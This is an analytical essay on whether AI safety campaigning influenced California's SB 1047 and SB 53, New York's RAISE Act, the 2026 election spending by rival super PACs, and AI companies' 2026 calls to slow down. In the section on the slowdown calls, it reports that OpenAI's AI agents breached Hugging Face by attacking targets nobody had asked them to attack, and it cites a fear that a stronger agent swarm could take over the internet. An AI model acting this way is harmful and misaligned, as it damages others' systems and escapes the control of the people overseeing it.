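In California, a campaign for an AI safety bill seemed to have won but then lost, and it got a weaker law a year later. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored it together with Encode and Economic Security California Action, a group that campaigns on economic power. Geoffrey Hinton, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress.

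That August, Wiener weakened the bill after criticism from companies including Anthropic. He dropped a proposed new regulator and a provision that would have let the state's attorney general sue over careless safety practices before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

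In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. His stated objection therefore can't have been decisive, unless he changed his mind. The two bills differed more in how much they required of companies.

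| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, after amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 | Governor signed it, September 2025 | Governor signed it, December 2025 |
| Main duty on developers | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and be able to shut a model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
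| Independent audits | Every year | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

This pattern suggests that industry opposition shaped the outcome. Companies had objected most to liability and to duties that could block a release, and SB 53 left those provisions out. By 2025 most leading developers had promised to publish safety frameworks, so the bill required little that they weren't already doing. Anthropic endorsed it, and the other large companies fought it far less than they had SB 1047, although trade groups still objected.

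The failed campaign for SB 1047 nevertheless contributed to the later law, SB 53. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, would advise him on rules for AI. Their report in June 2025 recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener added its recommendations to SB 53 that July. Without a veto of SB 1047 to explain, Newsom would have had less reason to appoint the group when he did. Such documented links between a campaign and a law are rare in this field.

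Newsom, a possible presidential candidate, may also have signed SB 53 to show that California would regulate AI while Trump would not. The Senate vote mattered too, because the ban would have stopped California from enforcing much of the law. California would probably have passed some law on AI transparency eventually, but without the sponsors' drafting it might have come later or left out frontier models. Protest seems to have contributed little. Most of the work was drafting, negotiating and gathering endorsements.

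New York's RAISE Act has a similar history. Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes wrote it, and the legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on wording much closer to California's before she signed it. The sponsors kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's, but lost most of the fines and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. In both states, campaigners persuaded legislators to accept more than the governor would. California's law may have helped Hochul weaken RAISE by giving her a text that companies already accepted, but it also made signing a bill easier to defend.

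### Money in the 2026 elections

Bores soon became the first big target of the industry's political spending. In August 2025 investors and technology executives had launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It wanted light federal regulation in place of state laws. Its main donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, then founded Public First to support candidates who favoured regulation.

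Public First's nonprofit arm had raised $80 million when Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Half of it came from Anthropic, so Public First is not a grassroots movement. The nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, and Anthropic was the only one it had disclosed, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The contest between the two networks was therefore partly between Anthropic and people connected with OpenAI, who were competing for the same customers and staff.

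| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Reported midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

According to the totals in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, 85% of Leading the Future's candidates were elected, against 59% of Public First's. The gap may reflect Leading the Future's choice of candidates, since it mostly supported people who were expected to win. If 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without its help, and the other eight each had a 50% chance, they would win 42 seats on average, one more than the 41 they actually won. Its record is therefore consistent with its money having had no effect.

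The Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June was a better test, because the two networks backed opposite sides. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, a prominent supporter of regulation, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, so Leading the Future could claim to have beaten him with about half the money. But Leicht notes that Lasher had been the presumptive nominee from the start, so Bores might have lost without any of this spending, or done worse without Public First's.

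The fight also brought Bores national attention and mobilised supporters of AI safety. Brockman later dropped a planned donation of another $25 million to Leading the Future amid strong objections from OpenAI's employees. The campaign spending may also have frightened other politicians away from the subject of AI. According to Leicht, congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take a stand on AI, because any race that attracted AI money became a race about AI. That would help the AI industry even if its candidates lost, since it mainly wants Congress to leave it alone.

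By November both networks had largely withdrawn from competitive races. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that just 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest late expenditure was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Reports of the network's spending on her range from just over $2 million to $4.8 million, depending on which affiliated groups they include.

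Supporters of regulation did well elsewhere. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, won House seats with Public First's help. Michigan elected Abdul El-Sayed to the Senate after he proposed an agency that could inspect AI companies and order a pause. According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a hostile account, he said in October that "at an absolute minimum" he wanted a pause in frontier development. PauseAI's main demand will have at least one supporter in the Senate.

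None of these results shows that AI decided the race, because Democrats won across the country. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes candidates in Texas and Ohio who used anger about data centres to defeat Republicans, but also "strong national headwinds" that carried Democrats to victory in places they had thought out of reach. Measuring AI's effect would require comparing similar districts where one Democrat campaigned on AI and another didn't. The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, doesn't fit the national swing. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that Guardrails Alliance, a newer group that favours regulation, had spent more than $1 million against him, but his defeat could have had many local causes.

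Many of the advertisements didn't help voters to judge AI policy either. Leading the Future's first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a Trump conservative and never mentioned AI directly. Voters who chose Gober after seeing it weren't endorsing light regulation. The data-centre ballots are better evidence of what voters wanted, because people voted on the issue itself.

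Donors' money also bought less loyalty than they may have hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said that members of Congress would now fear voters more than pro-AI spending, according to the syndicated report in NDTV Profit. That seems right for legislators who might otherwise have opposed popular rules. It is less clear that this fear will produce a law, because 41 senators can block most bills.

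The elections can't explain why Congress began working on a law that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Freedom Bunker, citing Reuters, reports that leading Republicans and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were already negotiating such a bill before November. If it passes in 2027, the election results may have affected its strength or timing, and both networks will probably claim credit.

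### Why AI companies began asking to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress in AI. Within nine hours, all four of the biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Campaigners had marched to the companies' offices for months to demand something similar, which raised the question of whether the marches had worked.

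| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February and March | Marches to AI company offices in London and San Francisco |
| Early June | Anthropic writes that it would expect to slow down or pause if others verifiably did |
| July | OpenAI discloses that its agents breached Hugging Face; another march in San Francisco |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
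| 12 September | Amodei's essay; Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis support its direction |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| November | Amodei proposes legislation |

The marches came early enough that they could have had some influence, but Amodei (2026) gives other reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says two things convinced him. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which he dates to roughly that summer, and the Hugging Face breach had shown a swarm of AI agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Campaigners had wanted a pause since 2023, but he thought one had "made little sense" then because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying their dangers.

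Amodei had a reason to prefer this account, since few chief executives would want to say protesters had changed their minds. But it fits the timing fairly well. The breach can't explain Anthropic's June statement, which came before it, but growing capabilities could explain both that statement and the September essay. The breach helps explain why rivals agreed so quickly. OpenAI had experienced it directly, and Amodei wrote that similar but less serious incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

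Employees probably had more influence than marchers. In a July letter, they asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei took the main phrase of his essay from that letter, which he linked to, and Altman repeated the phrase when he agreed. Their use of such a distinctive phrase is some evidence that the letter influenced them. However, Amodei had signed the letter himself, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), so it may have expressed a view he already held.

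Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Coxon resigned four days before the essay appeared, and that Jon Benton, another Anthropic employee who had recently quit, had also complained that companies were spending too little on safety. The essay was long and included a new commitment on outside evaluators, so Anthropic probably didn't put it together in four days. Coxon may have affected the essay's timing, or the attention it received, more than its proposals.

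If employees did influence the companies, earlier efforts to work from the inside deserve part of the credit. People who feared advanced AI had been taking jobs at these companies for years, and some were then in a position to object. But nobody has counted how many of the letter's signatories came from that community, and other signatories may have changed their minds because of what they saw at work.

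Commercial motives are the main rival explanation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that critics had long dismissed such warnings as marketing for powerful products. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests the companies might want rules that keep out new competitors. A slowdown agreed in 2026 would also have suited Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies then furthest ahead.

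These motives are real, but most of them can't explain the change by themselves because they already existed in 2024. Companies also wanted to impress customers and hold off competitors when Amodei called a pause an extreme position that year. Anthropic's share offering was new, but it doesn't explain why Altman agreed. He had decided not to take OpenAI public in 2026, saying that safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment", according to Zee News' *It can take over the internet*. Musk's support was weaker evidence because he gave up so little by offering it. He had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and launched his own AI company a few months later.

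David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers, rejected the idea. In a post quoted at length in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), he asked why the companies needed government permission to slow down, and he suspected "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. He dismissed Amodei's November plan in the same terms. His question is fair, since a company certain that it was going too fast could slow down immediately. The companies can answer that slowing down alone would give a rival the lead, and that antitrust law might forbid them to agree on a common pace. Sacks could still be right about their motive, because a company could fear AI and also want rules that help it.

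The companies' actions since then are better evidence than their statements. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and had begun working with some by November. OpenAI promised to do the same. These are real concessions to outside scrutiny, but they don't slow AI development. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one.

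Governments have given the companies little of what they asked for. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. The accord of 29 September commits its six signatories to internal controls, independent audits and oversight by a committee of each company's board. Companies can break it without legal penalty, and it sets no limit on the speed of development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". By December, the November proposals had met with "a chilly reception", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

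The companies would probably have said much the same things in September without the marches, but probably not without the breach or the jump in capabilities, or at least not all on the same day. Campaigners may have had a slower effect by keeping the idea of a pause in circulation for three years, which gave executives something to adapt when they became alarmed. The conditional form of Anthropic's June statement resembles what Stop the AI Race had demanded in March, but executives had been saying for years that they would slow down if their rivals did.

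### What a wider sample adds

These four cases are all famous, and three of them concern American lawmakers and elections. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined 43 disputes over AI from several countries. They found 87 candidates by searching a database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and by adding cases from two earlier academic studies and from the news. They kept those in which identifiable people had made a concrete demand of an identifiable party responsible for the AI, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer revealed new kinds of dispute.

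This method is good for finding out how disputes unfold, but it can't show how often campaigns succeed. Newspapers and databases rarely record quiet failures, and the researchers knew how each dispute had ended when they looked for the causes. Reviewers also disagreed with the first coding in 12 of the 43 cases, mostly because it had missed some of the available evidence.

Campaigns succeeded fastest when the harm was visible, it was obvious who was responsible, and there was an easy alternative. In 2020 British students got rid of an algorithm that had lowered their A-level grades, because the government could easily use teachers' assessments instead. Pi and colleagues class the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause among the cases with little or no result. The harm it warned of hadn't happened yet, and its demand threatened the commercial plans of a whole industry. They found the same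 two obstacles in a dispute over facial recognition in São Paulo's metro and in protests by Google employees against a contract with the Israeli government, and in each case publicity and a coalition weren't enough to overcome them.

That pattern fits the four decisions here. Senators gave up almost nothing by deleting the ban on state laws, and California's companies could live with SB 53 because they already did most of what it required. A pause would require companies to give up far more. The Hugging Face breach removed part of one obstacle by giving campaigners a real incident to point to, and companies responded by accepting evaluators and proposing pacing laws, which demand less of them than a halt would. Pi and colleagues suggest that campaigners facing these obstacles may get further by first collecting evidence and winning procedural safeguards. They also warn that campaigners still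 have work to do after winning a promise. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace a formula that had cut disabled people's care budgets, and still hadn't finished doing so in 2026. Even a completed change may not last, as the reversal of Biden's executive order shows.

| Case | Inside work | Outside pressure | Best rival explanation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate vote on state AI laws, 2025 | State officials' objections; talks between senators | Populist conservatives, child-safety advocates, a broad alliance that included AI safety groups | Blackburn's ambitions and her state's music industry | Fairly strong for conservative pressure; weak for AI safety groups, weakest for PauseAI |
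| SB 1047 and SB 53, 2024–25 | Sponsors' drafting; expert report; negotiation with companies | Endorsements from actors, scientists and AI company employees | SB 53 asked little of companies, and Newsom wanted to lead on AI | Strong that the first bill shaped the second; weak for protest |
| US elections, 2026 | Little direct role | More than $117 million from two rival networks; anger about data centres | National swing to the Democrats; money spent on likely winners | Weak for the effect of money on results; moderate for its effect on politicians' willingness to discuss AI |
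| Companies' calls to slow down, 2026 | Employees' letter and objections inside companies | Marches, Coxon's public resignation | Faster AI progress and the Hugging Face breach, with commercial motives as a further influence | Moderate for employees; weak for marches |
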